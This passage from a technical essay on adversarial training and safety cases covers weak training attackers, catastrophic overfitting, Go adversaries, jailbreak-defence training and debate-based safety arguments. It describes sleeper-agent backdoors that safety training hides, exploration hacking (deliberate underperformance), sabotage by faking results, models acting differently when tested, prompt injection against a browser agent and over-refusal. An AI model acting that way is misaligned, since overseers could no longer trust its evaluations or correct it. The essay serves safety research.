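The smoothed function φₛ is called a *Moreau envelope*. For φ(x) = |x| and ℓ = 1, the slope at x = 0.001, close to the minimum, is 1 for φ but only 0.002 for φₛ. In general, if the slope of φₛ at x has size at most s, then φ has a subgradient of size at most s at some point within a distance s/(2ℓ) of x.

Suppose the inner search comes within δ of the true maximum at every step, and the slope of f is bounded. For weights drawn at random from a run of T steps, with suitably chosen step sizes, Jin and colleagues prove that the expected squared slope of φₛ is at most

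(a term that shrinks as 1/√T) + 4ℓδ.

Longer training removes the first term but not the second. With ℓ = 1 and δ = 0.01, the guarantee stops improving at a slope of about 0.2, and halving it requires a search four times as accurate.

### When the attacker's problem is strongly concave

If f is strongly concave in y, with downward curvature of at least μ, an attack whose loss is within δ of the maximum is also within √(2δ/μ) of the best response. *Stackelberg Games with Convex Risk Measures* (2026) uses the same step to turn an approximate follower's shortfall in payoff into a distance. If the leader's gradient changes by at most L per unit of change in the attack, the error in that gradient is at most L√(2δ/μ).

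Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi (2017) obtain the corresponding result for a whole training run in *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training*. The average expected squared slope of φ is at most 2L²δ/μ plus a term that shrinks as 1/√T. They describe 2L²δ/μ as a fixed effect that doesn't depend on the length of training.

The follower with θ = ½ shows that this term can't be made smaller in general. In this example, L = 1 and μ = ½, so the term is 4δ. The leader's gradient is zero everywhere, so the leader stays where it starts. At x = 0.2, the gap is 0.01 and the slope of φ is 0.2, whose square is exactly 4 × 0.01.

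Like Lin and colleagues, Sinha and colleagues create the strong concavity by penalizing the attacker for moving each input, which requires a smooth loss. They prove that finding the worst perturbation is NP-hard for networks with ReLU units, which are not smooth, and recommend smooth units instead. They also limit their claim to small or moderate amounts of robustness, because a large penalty keeps the attacker close to the original input.

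Penalizing the attacker's moves makes the attacker weaker, but the developer can account for this exactly. Suppose the penalty is ½py², where p sets its strength, and real attackers are limited to |y| ≤ 1. The penalty on a real attack is then at most ½p, so the worst-case loss is at most ½p plus the highest penalized loss. For f = xy at x = 0.1, this bound is 0.505 when p = 1 but 0.1, the true worst case, when p = 0.1. Sinha and colleagues prove a general version in which the attacker has a limit on the average transport cost of moving the data, and the best choice of p makes the bound exact. If the search for the strongest penalized attack is inexact, the developer must also add its shortfall to the bound.

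### When the players' losses differ

If the attacker, who is the follower, has its own objective, an inexact reply also distorts the part of the leader's gradient that accounts for the attacker's reaction. *Bilevel Optimization with Lower-Level Uniform Convexity* (2026) bounds the error in the leader's gradient by a constant times the attacker's distance from its best response. The constant contains a term in 1/μ², where μ measures the curvature of the attacker's problem, so reducing the curvature to a tenth can raise that term a hundredfold.

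*Bilevel Learning via Strategically Inexact Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2025) separates two errors: the follower's distance from its best response, and the error in solving the linear equations that predict the follower's reaction. The developer can tighten both tolerances during training, but here too the constants worsen as the curvature falls.

Avoiding those linear equations can require a much more accurate search. *Bridging Constraints and Stochasticity* (2025) gives a method that needs no second derivatives, but the follower must come within order α³ of its target to keep the error in the leader's gradient to order α. Reducing that error tenfold therefore requires a search about a thousand times more accurate.

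These errors also differ from ordinary noise. *EXOTIC* (2025), which studies min-max problems with a time-limited inner solver, points out that the resulting errors are biased and depend on the computing budget. In a zero-sum game, a search that stops early always understates φ, so averaging over many batches doesn't cancel the error.

*When the Correct Model Fails* (Salinas-Rodriguez, Rogers and Li, 2025) appears to point the other way. It proves that a leader with a wrong model of the follower's best response can have a lower cost than one with the right model. In its games, however, the leader receives new information before the game ends and both players revise their strategies. A model with fixed weights cannot revise its strategy, and no mistake about the follower can bring its worst-case loss below the minimum of φ.

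### Where would a language-model attacker's δ come from?

The guarantees of Jin and colleagues and of Sinha and colleagues require a single δ that holds throughout training, because the leader may move from a model with a small gap to one with a larger gap. In the game with θ = 0.4, the gap is zero at the robust point but reaches 0.36 at x = 1. Setting δ to 0.36 gives a bound of 1.2 on the slope of φ, which is useless because the slope never exceeds 1 in this range.

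No such number is available for a language-model attacker, because nobody has proved how close it comes to the worst prompt. Stronger attacks, like those that beat the MAGIC defender, give a lower bound on the gap at one model, but the theorems need an upper bound at every model reached during training. *A sequential smoothing majorant stochastic approximation method for nonconvex nonconcave minimax problems* (2026) notes that even reliably approximating the slope of φ typically requires global maximisation, which is hard when the attacker's problem is not concave.

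Work on language models as leaders and followers often leaves this step open. *Stackelberg Self-Annotation* (2025) proves local convergence when the follower plays exact best responses. It suggests that procedures that approximate those responses can also converge, but does not state how close the approximation must be. *A Stackelberg Framework for Resource-Aware LLM Agents* (2026) measures the follower's shortfall separately but explicitly makes no claim about how much it changes the leader's payoff.

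*Can You Trust Your Preference Models?* (Formenti, Agrawal and Garg, 2026) does obtain a uniform δ, but in an idealised setting. Its game tests preference models, which predict which of two responses a person would prefer. The leader writes a response to a prompt, and the follower, after seeing it, writes an alternative that makes five preference models disagree as much as possible. The leader tries to keep the disagreement low, and a penalty discourages each player from drifting away from its original behaviour.

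If each player is a table of probabilities, the follower has a separate problem for every prompt and response, and its solution doesn't change as the leader learns. The gap after t updates is then at most

D(1 − ηw)ᵗ,

where D is the range of the disagreement score, η is the follower's learning rate and w is the weight of its penalty. The score is a variance of probabilities, so D is at most 0.25. If ηw is 0.1, then after 50 updates the gap is below 0.0013 for every prompt and response.

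This bound depends on updating every entry in the table at every step. A neural network updates on a small sample of prompts, so the theorem doesn't cover it. Formenti and colleagues also train neural versions of both players. They start with equal learning rates and gradually raise the follower's relative rate, because starting at the intended ratio can make training unstable.

### Which weaknesses can a faster follower repair?

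A training attacker can be weak because it takes too few steps, its set of attacks is too small, or it has the wrong objective. Increasing the timescale ratio τ fixes only the first problem.

In the game f = −½x² + xy − ¼y², training reaches the robust point once τ exceeds 2 if the follower continues from its last attack. Robustness training, however, usually restarts the attack for every leader step. If the follower restarts from y = 0 each time, slowing the leader doesn't help, because θ depends only on the follower's own steps. The developer then has to give the follower more steps or larger ones.

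A higher ratio of learning rates can't enlarge the set of attacks available to the follower. In the example with the limit of 0.5, the follower's gradient at x = 1 is 0.75 and points towards larger attacks, but the limit rules them out. An attacker is restricted in the same way if it can shift a prompt's embeddings but can't add tokens, or if it sends a single message when real attackers can hold a conversation. A follower stuck on the wrong peak is similarly restricted, because its attack is the best only within a smaller set around that peak.

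A follower that perfectly optimises the wrong objective can still reverse the direction of training. Suppose the follower's objective in the same game includes a penalty of ½py² that real attackers don't face. Its best response becomes y = 2x/(1 + 2p), which is the same as stopping at θ = 1/(1 + 2p). For p above ½, θ is below ½ and the robust point is unstable at every ratio τ. The same kind of penalty stabilises training for f = xy, so a developer who adds it to stop cycling may drive a different model away from its safest weights.

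An objective can also be wrong because it is a proxy for the harm that matters, as in the cross-entropy attack on image classifiers. In the game of Formenti and colleagues, the follower looks for disagreement among five preference models because human preferences aren't available during training. The researchers acknowledge that all five models may agree on the wrong answer. Even a follower with no gap on its own objective would miss that error.

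A developer acting as leader can limit the damage by planning cautiously if it knows roughly what the real attacker wants. *Learning to Steer Learners in Games* (2025) studies a leader that estimates the follower's payoffs in a game with finitely many actions. Once the estimate is accurate enough, the leader can plan for the least favourable payoffs consistent with it, and its loss is then at most proportional to the remaining error. With a less accurate estimate, the leader may be unable to tell which replies the follower would ever choose.

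## What has happened when the training adversary was weak?

The best-documented case of a follower that takes too few steps comes from image classifiers. The attack that needs the least computation takes one step from the original image, changing every pixel by the maximum allowed amount in the direction given by the gradient. Each round of training then needs only two gradient computations, compared with eight for the seven-step search of Mądry and colleagues.

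### Robustness lost within one pass through the data

In *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020) monitored a CIFAR-10 classifier during single-step training, with changes to each pixel limited to the usual 8 brightness levels. For about the first twenty passes through the data, the single-step attack was nearly as strong as a multi-step one, under which the average loss was never more than 5% higher.

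Around pass 23, accuracy under the multi-step search fell from 40.1% to 0.0%, while accuracy under the single-step attack used in training rose from 43.5% to 86.7%. A developer who measured only the training attack would have thought that robustness had doubled.

This is the sharply curved loss that Tramèr and colleagues had warned of. Andriushchenko and Flammarion measured the effect by comparing the gradient at an image with the gradient at a random point within the limit. The similarity between the two is 1 if the loss is linear in that region and about 0 if the gradients are unrelated. It dropped sharply when robustness collapsed. The collapse also occurred in a network with a single convolutional layer, so it doesn't require a large or deep network.

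*Fast is better than free* calls the collapse *catastrophic overfitting* and proposes fixing it by starting the single step from a random point within the limit. The table gives results for CIFAR-10, again with a limit of 8. Accuracy under attack is measured using a 50-step search with ten restarts.

| Start of the single step | Step size | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
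| Original image | 8 | 85.2% | 0.0% |
| Perturbation from the previous batch | 8 | 86.0% | 42.4% |
| Random point | 8 | 85.3% | 44.0% |
| Random point | 10 | 83.8% | 46.1% |
| Random point | 16 | 86.1% | 0.0% |

The paper concludes that defenders don't need strong adversaries during training. It supports this with two small MNIST networks, for which a verification program can calculate the exact worst case. On 96.8% of images, no perturbation up to 0.1, on a scale from 0 to 1, could fool the network trained with a single-step search, compared with 96.7% for the network trained with a 40-step search. But both networks had trained with a limit of 0.3, and verification at that limit took too long, so the comparison covers only an easier test.

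Andriushchenko and Flammarion found that the random start fixes single-step training only within a narrow range. On CIFAR-10, it raised the largest limit at which this training worked from 6 to 9, but at 10, accuracy under attack was again 0%. The "free" method of Shafahi and colleagues also collapsed at larger limits.

### Why did a random start help?

*Fast is better than free* attributes the benefit to more varied perturbations. A single step from the original image changes each pixel by the full allowed amount or not at all, so a network may learn to resist only those changes. A stronger search against the collapsed networks tended to find perturbations between these extremes.

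To test this explanation, Andriushchenko and Flammarion ran a ten-step search and then forced every pixel to one end of its range, which removed the variety. Accuracy under attack was 50.6%, compared with 50.5% for the ordinary ten-step search, so variety of this kind doesn't seem to matter.

Their own explanation is that a random start makes the average perturbation smaller. With a limit of 8 and a step of 10, a pixel that starts at a random point and stops at the limit moves by about 7.1 (root mean square). The error of a linear prediction grows roughly with the square of the distance, so the prediction is more reliable over a shorter step. They then reduced the step to 7 and used no random start. When they stopped training before any collapse, the result was 45.4%, almost the same as the 45.6% with a random start.

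Their remedy, *GradAlign*, penalises the classifier when its gradients disagree within the permitted region. If the loss is exactly linear there, a single step finds the follower's best response, so the best-response gap is zero. The penalty therefore leaves the attacker unchanged and steers the leader towards models on which this attacker can get close to the best response. It prevented the collapse even at large limits, but computing it takes extra time. In *Fast Adversarial Training with Noise Augmentation*, Niu, Zhang and colleagues (2022) wrote that avoiding the collapse at large limits without extra computation was still an unsolved problem, and proposed adding noise to the images instead.

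A developer can detect the collapse with little computation. *Fast is better than free* recommends running a five-step attack on one batch of training images after each pass, and stopping when accuracy suddenly drops. In the first row of the table, stopping then would have kept a network with 38.9% accuracy under attack, although its clean accuracy was only 71.1%. The check works because the collapse is so large that a slightly better attack reveals it. A five-step attack might miss a smaller gap, or one that opened gradually.

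### Gradients that mislead the attacker

Catastrophic overfitting is an accidental form of *gradient masking*, where an attacker can learn little from a model's gradients about where harmful inputs lie. Some published defences have relied on this effect, often without their designers realising it. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined nine defences from a single machine-learning conference in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018). Seven relied on gradient masking, and the researchers defeated six of these completely and the seventh in part.

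Training against a multi-step search protected models much better, and *Fast is better than free* still described the method as robust in 2020. Xhonneux and colleagues later adapted it to language models. But weak tests are still a problem. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues reported that most published defences for language models fail against attackers who adapt to them.

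### Go programs that lose to newly trained adversaries

A follower can also take many steps and still explore too few strategies. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) studies this problem in the board game Go, which should favour the defender because the game is zero-sum, the rules limit the possible moves, and the best programs play far better than any human.

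Researchers trained an adversary that won 97% of its games against KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program. Human amateurs could beat the adversary, but it beat KataGo because KataGo misjudges groups of stones that form a closed ring. KataGo's developer then added positions with such rings to the training data, and the new versions played well against that adversary.

Tseng and colleagues tried a more thorough defence, with nine rounds of alternating training:

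1. Freeze the adversary and train the program until its win rate levels off. It plays 18% of its games against the adversary and the rest against itself.
2. Freeze the program and train the adversary until it wins most games or reaches a limit on computation.

Each player continued from its weights in the previous round. The program quickly learned to win more than 95% of its games against the latest adversary. It also kept beating older adversaries, and new adversaries could still beat older programs. Both sides retained what they had learned, unlike the players in the f = xy game, who circle endlessly.

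The final program still lost to newly trained adversaries. In the table, a visit is one step of the search a program runs before choosing a move, so more visits mean stronger play. Tseng and colleagues consider KataGo superhuman at 64 visits or more.

| Defended program | New adversary | Program's visits | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| KataGo, December 2023 | Strategy without rings | 512 | 91% |
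| KataGo, December 2023 | Ring strategy | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Ring strategy | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds | Ninth-round adversary | 65,536 | 42% |
| After nine rounds | Separately trained | 512 | 81% |
| After nine rounds | Separately trained | 4,096 | 4% |

The separately trained adversary is the best test, because it started from an early, unspecialised version of the original adversary and never played against the intermediate programs. Training it took less than 5% of the computation used to train the defended program, compared with 26% for the ninth-round adversary.

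The nine rounds did provide some protection. The separately trained adversary levelled off at a 4% win rate against the defended program at 4,096 visits, after about 1,400 days of computing on a single graphics processor. The original adversary had quickly learned to beat the undefended program at high visit counts. The defence therefore made some attacks take much more computing, but the ninth-round adversary still won often, even at 65,536 visits.

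Win rates during training were also misleading. The adversaries of rounds five, six and eight did poorly against the programs they were trained against, which made those programs look unusually robust. But the ninth-round adversary beat every program in the series. Tseng and colleagues conclude that the weak adversaries had got stuck in local optima. A developer who stopped after round five because the adversary was losing would have wrongly concluded that the program was safe.

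All the adversaries in the nine rounds exploited rings. The rings differed in size, position and the stones inside them, which are trivial differences to human players. The program learned to handle each variation without learning the general idea. The only strategy without rings came from an adversary that also started from the early, unspecialised version, which suggests that an attacker's starting point can limit what it finds.

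The type of network doesn't seem to be the cause. Tseng and colleagues trained a strong program with a transformer instead of KataGo's convolutional network, and it lost 78% of its games to a ring strategy at 65,536 visits. They suspect self-play, because playing only copies of itself gives a program little incentive to explore strategies that exploit its own weaknesses. They haven't tested this directly, and they concede that the problem may lie in deep learning more generally.

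### Attacks that language-model training left out

AdvGame trained only against readable attacks, and its advantage over Self-RedTeam disappeared when Paulus and colleagues tested the Qwen defenders with unreadable ones. The two established attack methods that produce readable text succeeded against Self-RedTeam on 37.2% and 40.3% of requests, at least four times as often as against AdvGame. The method that produces unreadable text succeeded on 23.4% of requests against Self-RedTeam and 25.3% against AdvGame.

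The unreadable attacks still succeeded less often against AdvGame's defender than against the original model, where they succeeded on 61.6% of requests. Training on a limited set of attacks can therefore help against other kinds, but results on the kinds used in training don't show how much.

It is more worrying when training makes the attack that the adversary missed harder to find. In *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger, Denison and colleagues (2024) trained language models to misbehave when a particular trigger appeared in the prompt. They then had another model write prompts that would cause the bad behaviour without the trigger, and trained the original models to behave well on those prompts. The bad behaviour almost disappeared when the trigger was absent, but the models still misbehaved nearly every time it was present. The training had taught them to recognise the trigger more precisely.

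Suppose a model misbehaves on 99% of prompts with the trigger and 30% of the attacker's prompts without it. Training can reduce the recorded rate from 30% to 0% while leaving the worst case at 99%. The gap between the two rates then grows from 69 to 99 percentage points. The developer also no longer sees the failures that might have helped them find the trigger.

The experiment by Hubinger and colleagues shows that training against an attacker that never finds the trigger can't remove the behaviour and may hide it. It doesn't show how often ordinary training produces such a trigger, because the researchers planted this one themselves.

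Attackers can also fine-tune models whose weights are public. Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, simulated this fine-tuning in an inner loop and trained the model to keep its safeguards afterwards. This is a leader-follower method in which the follower's strategy is a whole training run. They reported that the safeguards survived hundreds of fine-tuning steps.

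Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024) retested this defence in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* and found that modest changes to the fine-tuning set-up could undo the protection. Even an inner loop that accurately simulates a few kinds of fine-tuning gives no bound for the others.

### A weaker attacker and a lower attack success rate

One result from Wen and colleagues seems to contradict all this. The full version of MAGIC begins by training the attacker on examples of rewritten requests. They also trained a variant that skips this step and uses the ordinary Qwen2.5-7B model as the initial attacker, which still learns during the game but starts out much weaker. Attacks from WildJailbreak succeeded against this variant's defender 8.0% of the time, compared with 19.8% for the full version's defender.

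The table compares the variants of the Qwen defender, with Qwen3Guard as the judge. The third column shows the share of attack-like harmless prompts that the defender answered. The last column shows the share of ordinary harmless prompts it answered in XSTest, a benchmark for unnecessary refusals.

| Training | Attack success, WildJailbreak | Harmless lookalikes answered | Ordinary harmless prompts answered |
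|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None (original model) | 70.1% | 99.2% | 94.0% |
| No attacker | 2.4% or 12.7% | 49.6% | 99.6% |
| Prepared attacker, then frozen | 12.7% | 91.6% | 81.2% |
| Unprepared attacker that learns | 8.0% | 87.6% | 88.8% |
| Full MAGIC | 19.8% | 96.8% | 94.5% |

The paper gives two different attack success rates for the defender trained without an attacker, but that defender clearly refused too much. It had never practised on harmless prompts that look like attacks, and it refused half of them. The defender trained with the unprepared attacker had a milder form of the same problem. It refused 31 of the 250 harmless lookalikes, compared with 8 for full MAGIC, so part of its lower attack success rate probably comes from refusing anything suspicious.

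But refusing more often doesn't by itself make a defender better or worse. MAGIC gives the defender 3 points more for refusing a harmful request than for answering it unsafely, and only 1 point more for answering a harmless request than for refusing it. Suppose half the prompts are harmful, every safe reply to a harmful request is a refusal, and every reply to a harmless one is safe. On WildJailbreak, the defender trained against the unprepared attacker would then earn about 1.32 on average, and the one from full MAGIC about 1.19, so the weaker attacker would have produced the better defender by MAGIC's own reward.

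The pattern is similar for Llama-3.1-8B. With the unprepared attacker, attack success was 4.1% and the model answered 84.0% of harmless lookalikes. With full MAGIC, the figures were 28.1% and 95.6%. But the unprepared attacker here was a Llama model without its usual safety refusals, so it was probably less handicapped than an ordinary safety-trained model would have been.

Another benchmark gave the opposite result. On plain HarmBench requests, attack success against the Qwen defender was 18.8% with the unprepared attacker and 1.9% with full MAGIC. This would be strong evidence for the prepared attacker, but the 18.8% may be an error, because the same defender refused at least 97% of plain harmful requests in three other benchmarks.

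Wen and colleagues argue that the prepared attacker gives the best balance between safety and usefulness, which is reasonable for a developer who cares a lot about unnecessary refusals. But the preparation included 20,000 harmless prompts rewritten to look like attacks, so the prepared attacker could also give the defender better practice in recognising harmless prompts of this kind. The comparison can't separate this benefit from the effect of stronger attacks on harmful requests.

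The comparison is also weak evidence about the worst case, because WildJailbreak's prompts are fixed and don't adapt to either defender. Wen and colleagues report results for their five automated attack methods against full MAGIC but not against the variants, so we don't know which has the higher φ(x). They also give only one result for each variant, with no measure of variation between training runs.

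In AdvGame, by contrast, training against a weaker attacker made the defender easier to jailbreak. When the attacker was trained only to follow the required format, attack success roughly doubled on WildJailbreak. It rose from 10.3% to 15.0% on DAN, a collection of jailbreak prompts from the internet, but barely changed on HarmBench, from 4.7% to 5.1%. General ability stayed about the same. The main comparison doesn't include refusals of harmless prompts, so it doesn't show whether the two defenders were equally willing to answer.

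A developer therefore can't tell from a fixed benchmark whether the training attacker was strong enough. To compare defenders more fairly, the developer could adjust them until they refuse the same number of harmless prompts, then train a new attacker against each.

### Attacking the model's internal state

*Latent adversarial training* works like the embedding attack of Xhonneux and colleagues, but lets the attacker change numbers deeper inside the network while the network processes a prompt. The attacker may then reach a harmful internal state without finding the prompt that would cause it, so this kind of training could help with hidden triggers.

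Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024) tested the idea on image classification, text classification and text generation in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*. Models trained against latent attacks were usually more robust to attacks that training had not included, and performed better on ordinary data, than models trained against attacks on the input. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, aimed the attacker at particular harmful behaviours. Their method outperformed R2D2 with far less computation. It also helped remove planted behaviours when the developer knew which behaviour to remove but not what triggered it.

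Latent training would bound the harm from real prompts only if the attacker's permitted changes covered every internal state that a real prompt can produce, and if the search for the most harmful change were accurate. The experiments establish neither condition. A developer can cover more prompts by allowing larger changes, but the model is then also trained against states that no prompt can produce, which may reduce its useful performance.

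### Training against many attackers

If a developer trains against several attackers and always uses the strongest, adding another can only reduce the gap for a given model. But the number of attackers matters less than their variety. In the (x − y)² game, training against just the two attacks y = 0 and y = 1 brings the model to its best choice, x = 1/2. Training against a hundred attacks spread between 0 and 0.1 would bring it to x = 0.05, where the worst-case loss is about 0.90 instead of 0.25.

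In the Go experiment, for example, the program's training data still included games against all the earlier adversaries. This protected it against those adversaries but not against new ones. Each adversary had started from the previous one, which probably limited the variety of attacks in the data.

Tseng and colleagues suggest methods that build a population of strategies by repeatedly adding a response to the current mixture. They also suggest using latent attacks to generate more attacks with the same amount of compute. They did not test either approach in Go.

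### Does more computation for the attacker help?

On CIFAR-10, training with more attack steps modestly improves accuracy under attack. With the same network and similar shortcuts to speed up training, *Fast is better than free* reports 46.1% accuracy under attack after 12 minutes of single-step training and 50.7% after 69 minutes with a seven-step search. The advantage grows when the attacker is allowed to change the image more. With a limit of 16, Andriushchenko and Flammarion measured 22.2% for single-step training with a random start, even when they stopped training before the collapse, and 30.7% for a ten-step search.

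Over the nine rounds in Go, finding attacks took 18 times as much computation as training the program to resist them. If a developer could halve the computation needed to find attacks, the same total would allow almost twice as many rounds. More rounds would help only if the new attacks differed enough from the old ones.

*Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, 2025) studied the balance between attack and defence for language models of very different sizes. Larger models were not consistently more robust without safety training, but they gained more from adversarial training and generalised better to new attacks. Attack success also rose predictably as attackers used more computation, and the attacker's advantage widened when both sides used more. A training attacker that was strong enough for one release may therefore be too weak for the next, even if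 its computation grows with the model's.

AI companies have begun to use attackers trained by reinforcement learning against their own deployed products. In December 2025, OpenAI described such an attacker in *Continuously Hardening ChatGPT Atlas Against Prompt Injection Attacks*. It searches for instructions that could mislead the company's browser agent when hidden in web pages and other content, and OpenAI trains the agent on the successful attacks. The attacker found strategies that had not appeared in the company's human testing or in outside reports. This is evidence that it searched more broadly than people had, but a different attacker might find strategies it missed.

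## What must a safety argument based on such training show, and how can it be tested?

A developer who wants to rely on adversarial training has to turn its results into a *safety case*, a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated setting. Anthropic thinks it is probably infeasible to guarantee an AI system's real-world safety mathematically. It still wants a safety case to be clear and checkable, and ideally to bound the probability of catastrophe. For a model trained against an adversary, the argument needs five premises:

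1. The loss f measures the harm that matters.
2. The equilibrium that training aims for fits the way the developer will deploy the model.
3. Training reached that equilibrium or came close to it.
4. The training attacker was at least as strong as real attackers.
5. The model behaves in deployment as it did in training.

### What the order of play contributes

The order of play doesn't help show that the loss measures the right harm, because both formulations take the loss as given. A stronger follower makes this premise more important, because it finds the judge's mistakes as well as the model's. If the judge marks some harmless replies as harmful, a follower that maximises f will steer conversations towards those replies, and the model will learn to avoid them.

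The sequential formulation is the natural fit for a model with fixed weights, since φ(x) is the loss that a fully informed attacker can cause after release. In a zero-sum game, a Nash equilibrium (x\*, y\*) also serves if there is one. For any other model x,

φ(x) ≥ f(x, y\*) ≥ f(x\*, y\*) = φ(x\*),

so no model has a lower worst-case loss than x\*. But a Nash equilibrium may not exist, and the final equality fails if the attacker maximises something other than f.

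Sequential theory also provides two guarantees about reaching the training target that training at equal speeds lacks. One applies to a fast follower and the other to an accurate inner search. But the first holds only near an equilibrium, and the second requires a search accuracy that nobody has established for language-model attackers.

Neither formulation shows that the training attacker was strong enough. The sequential one makes this easier to examine, because the inner maximisation is a separate step that the developer can run for longer to see how much the loss rises. When both players move at once, a change in the loss could come from either of them. The strength of real attackers is also unknown, which Kim and colleagues list among the main limits of red-teaming.

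The fifth premise is closely related to the fourth. Apart from random sampling, a model with fixed weights behaves differently only if its input differs. If the follower could send every input the model will meet in deployment, φ(x) would already cover any change in behaviour. An attacker used in training rarely has that much freedom, and may not find the input that matters, such as a hidden trigger. Kim and colleagues add that models may behave differently when they can tell that they are being evaluated, so a single round of tests before release isn't enough.

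### Does a safe model need a converged training run?

A claim that the worst-case loss φ(x) is at most some limit c concerns one set of weights and the best reply to them, not how training arrived at those weights. Convergence is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for a low φ(x). In the game f = xy, with x and y between −1 and 1, training at equal speeds cycles forever, but a developer who happens to stop at x = 0 has the safest possible model. In the game f = ½x² + xy + ¼y², with y between −1 and 3, training converges to a model with a worst-case loss of 2.25, although a model with a worst-case loss of 0.875 was available.

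An argument based on a Nash equilibrium consists of two separate claims. The first is that the attacker is playing a best response to the model. If so, the model's worst-case loss φ(x\*) equals f(x\*, y\*), its loss against that attacker, which the developer can read from the training record. The second is that the model is playing a best response to the attacker. Together, the claims imply that no other model would have had a lower worst-case loss, which matters to a regulator who asks whether the developer could have done better. The second claim isn't needed to show that this model meets a fixed limit.

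A developer therefore needs the premise about the attacker in both the Nash and Stackelberg formulations. In either one, if the training attacker falls short of the worst case by g, the recorded loss understates φ(x) by g. Self-RedTeam's theorem uses the defender's best response to show that the recorded loss is at most 0, but a developer can measure that loss directly.

### When convergence still matters

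A test of φ(x) stops applying once the weights change. Suppose the developer in the f = xy game tests the model at x = 0 and y = 1 and finds a worst-case loss of 0. If training continues with a step size of 0.1, the model reaches x = −1 thirteen steps later, where the worst-case loss is 1. A product that is continually trained on new attacks always has this problem. If the run had settled at a stable equilibrium, further small updates of the same kind would have kept the model close to the tested version, though fine-tuning for a different purpose could still move it away.

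*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticises work on alignment safety cases because such cases tend to justify a system after development, whereas older safety-critical industries use a safety case to manage hazards throughout a system's life. An argument that rests only on tests of the final weights is open to this criticism.

Developers also have to make decisions before there is a final model to test. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that in August 2026 OpenAI held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run while it gathered evidence from smaller ones. Such evidence is useful only if the large run is likely to turn out like the small ones. A convergence theorem could support that prediction if it showed that the endpoint didn't depend on anything that changes with scale. The theorems about τ don't show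 this, because the threshold τ\* depends on the game, and changing the network's size changes the game. A ratio τ that was high enough in the small run may therefore be too low in the large one.

### A safety case built on debate

Convergence is most needed when people can't judge the finished model's answers. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) considers an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage that research, for example by faking results. The agent works in an offline datacentre for perhaps 12 hours and sends back something like a research paper, after which the developers reset the datacentre. They train the agent by prover-estimator debate, with Alice as the prover and Bob as the estimator.

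The sketch, which comes from the UK AI Security Institute, rests on four claims:

1. Training has reached an approximate global equilibrium of the debate game.
2. At any such equilibrium, the agent makes mistakes in at most a small fraction of cases.
3. Continued training during deployment keeps the error rate below a limit.
4. With so few errors, the agent can't cause an unacceptable outcome.

The first claim requires that an equilibrium exists between models of realistic size, that training has reached a local equilibrium, and that this local equilibrium is approximately global. As evidence that training has reached a local equilibrium, Buhl and colleagues suggest checking that further training brings diminishing returns and that the outputs look roughly reasonable. The spurious point in ½x² + xy + ¼y² would pass the check for diminishing returns, since both players stop improving there.

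For the third part, they cite a proof that equilibria of leader-follower games are easy to compute when each strategy is a table, but concede that their own game isn't of this kind. They have no good evidence that gradient descent won't get stuck in a poor local solution. They think the main danger is *exploration hacking*, in which a model avoids trying strategies that would earn a high reward so that training doesn't reinforce those strategies. They call this judgement mostly a hunch and leave its evidence box blank.

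A Bob who did this would be a deliberately weak follower. Buhl and colleagues don't know how to rule this out, but they propose several partial checks. A developer could draw many samples from a trusted model to estimate how much reward more exploration would find, or train Bob further with Alice held fixed. If Alice's reward then hardly fell, they would treat that as evidence against exploration hacking by Alice. It would be more direct evidence that Bob was already near a best response, unless the retrained Bob was also deliberately underperforming.

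The sketch uses Nash equilibrium, in which neither debater can gain by changing policy alone, while the theorem of Brown-Cohen and colleagues covers Stackelberg equilibria, in which Alice commits first. This difference matters little, because every Nash equilibrium of a zero-sum game gives a Stackelberg one. An advantage of the Stackelberg version is that an equilibrium with Alice as leader always exists when there are finitely many strategies, as the theorem assumes, whereas a Nash equilibrium may not exist unless the players randomise.

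The theorem also shows how close to equilibrium training has to come. Suppose that changing the probability of each subclaim by δ changes the conclusion with probability at most ρδ, and that the debate has d rounds of subclaims. If other conditions hold, Alice answers more than a share 1 − 5ε of questions correctly whenever both players are within α of optimal play, where

α < ε / ρᵈ⁺¹.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of deciding whether most studies support a drug when two-thirds of them do, for which ρ = 4. With three rounds and ε = 0.01, the guarantee is 95% accuracy, and α must be below 0.00004 on a payoff scale from −1 to 1. Each additional round divides this limit on α by four.

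Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that a developer can tell from Alice's average payoff whether training has succeeded. In this example, an honest Alice can secure about 0.004, and a strong enough Bob can limit an Alice who is right only half the time to about 0.002. But the less accurate Alice might also earn 0.004 against a weak Bob, so a high payoff is evidence of success only if Bob is near his best response.

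They recommend giving Bob several updates for each of Alice's so that he stays close to that response. Bob may also need to be large. Their bound on a sufficient size for him includes a factor of (ρᵈ⁺¹/ε)², about 650 million here, although a much smaller Bob may be enough in practice.

The other claims have gaps too. Buhl and colleagues leave the evidence for stable arguments blank and expect reliable human judgement to be among the hardest parts to secure. The last claim also limits where the argument applies. Sabotage in the datacentre is assumed to take many bad actions, so a low average error rate is enough. It isn't enough for a public chat model, because an attacker can repeat any prompt that works. Buhl and colleagues say their sketch fails where a few errors can do great harm, and that current techniques don't support a strong argument of this kind even in lower-stakes settings.

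### What OpenAI asks of its own training runs

In September 2026, OpenAI published guidelines for safety cases that cover training itself. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues, and treats a full safety case as a goal. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, the guidelines focus on alignment training, containment and monitoring. They recommend that developers track whether models recognise that they are being tested, and set thresholds that would block a run.

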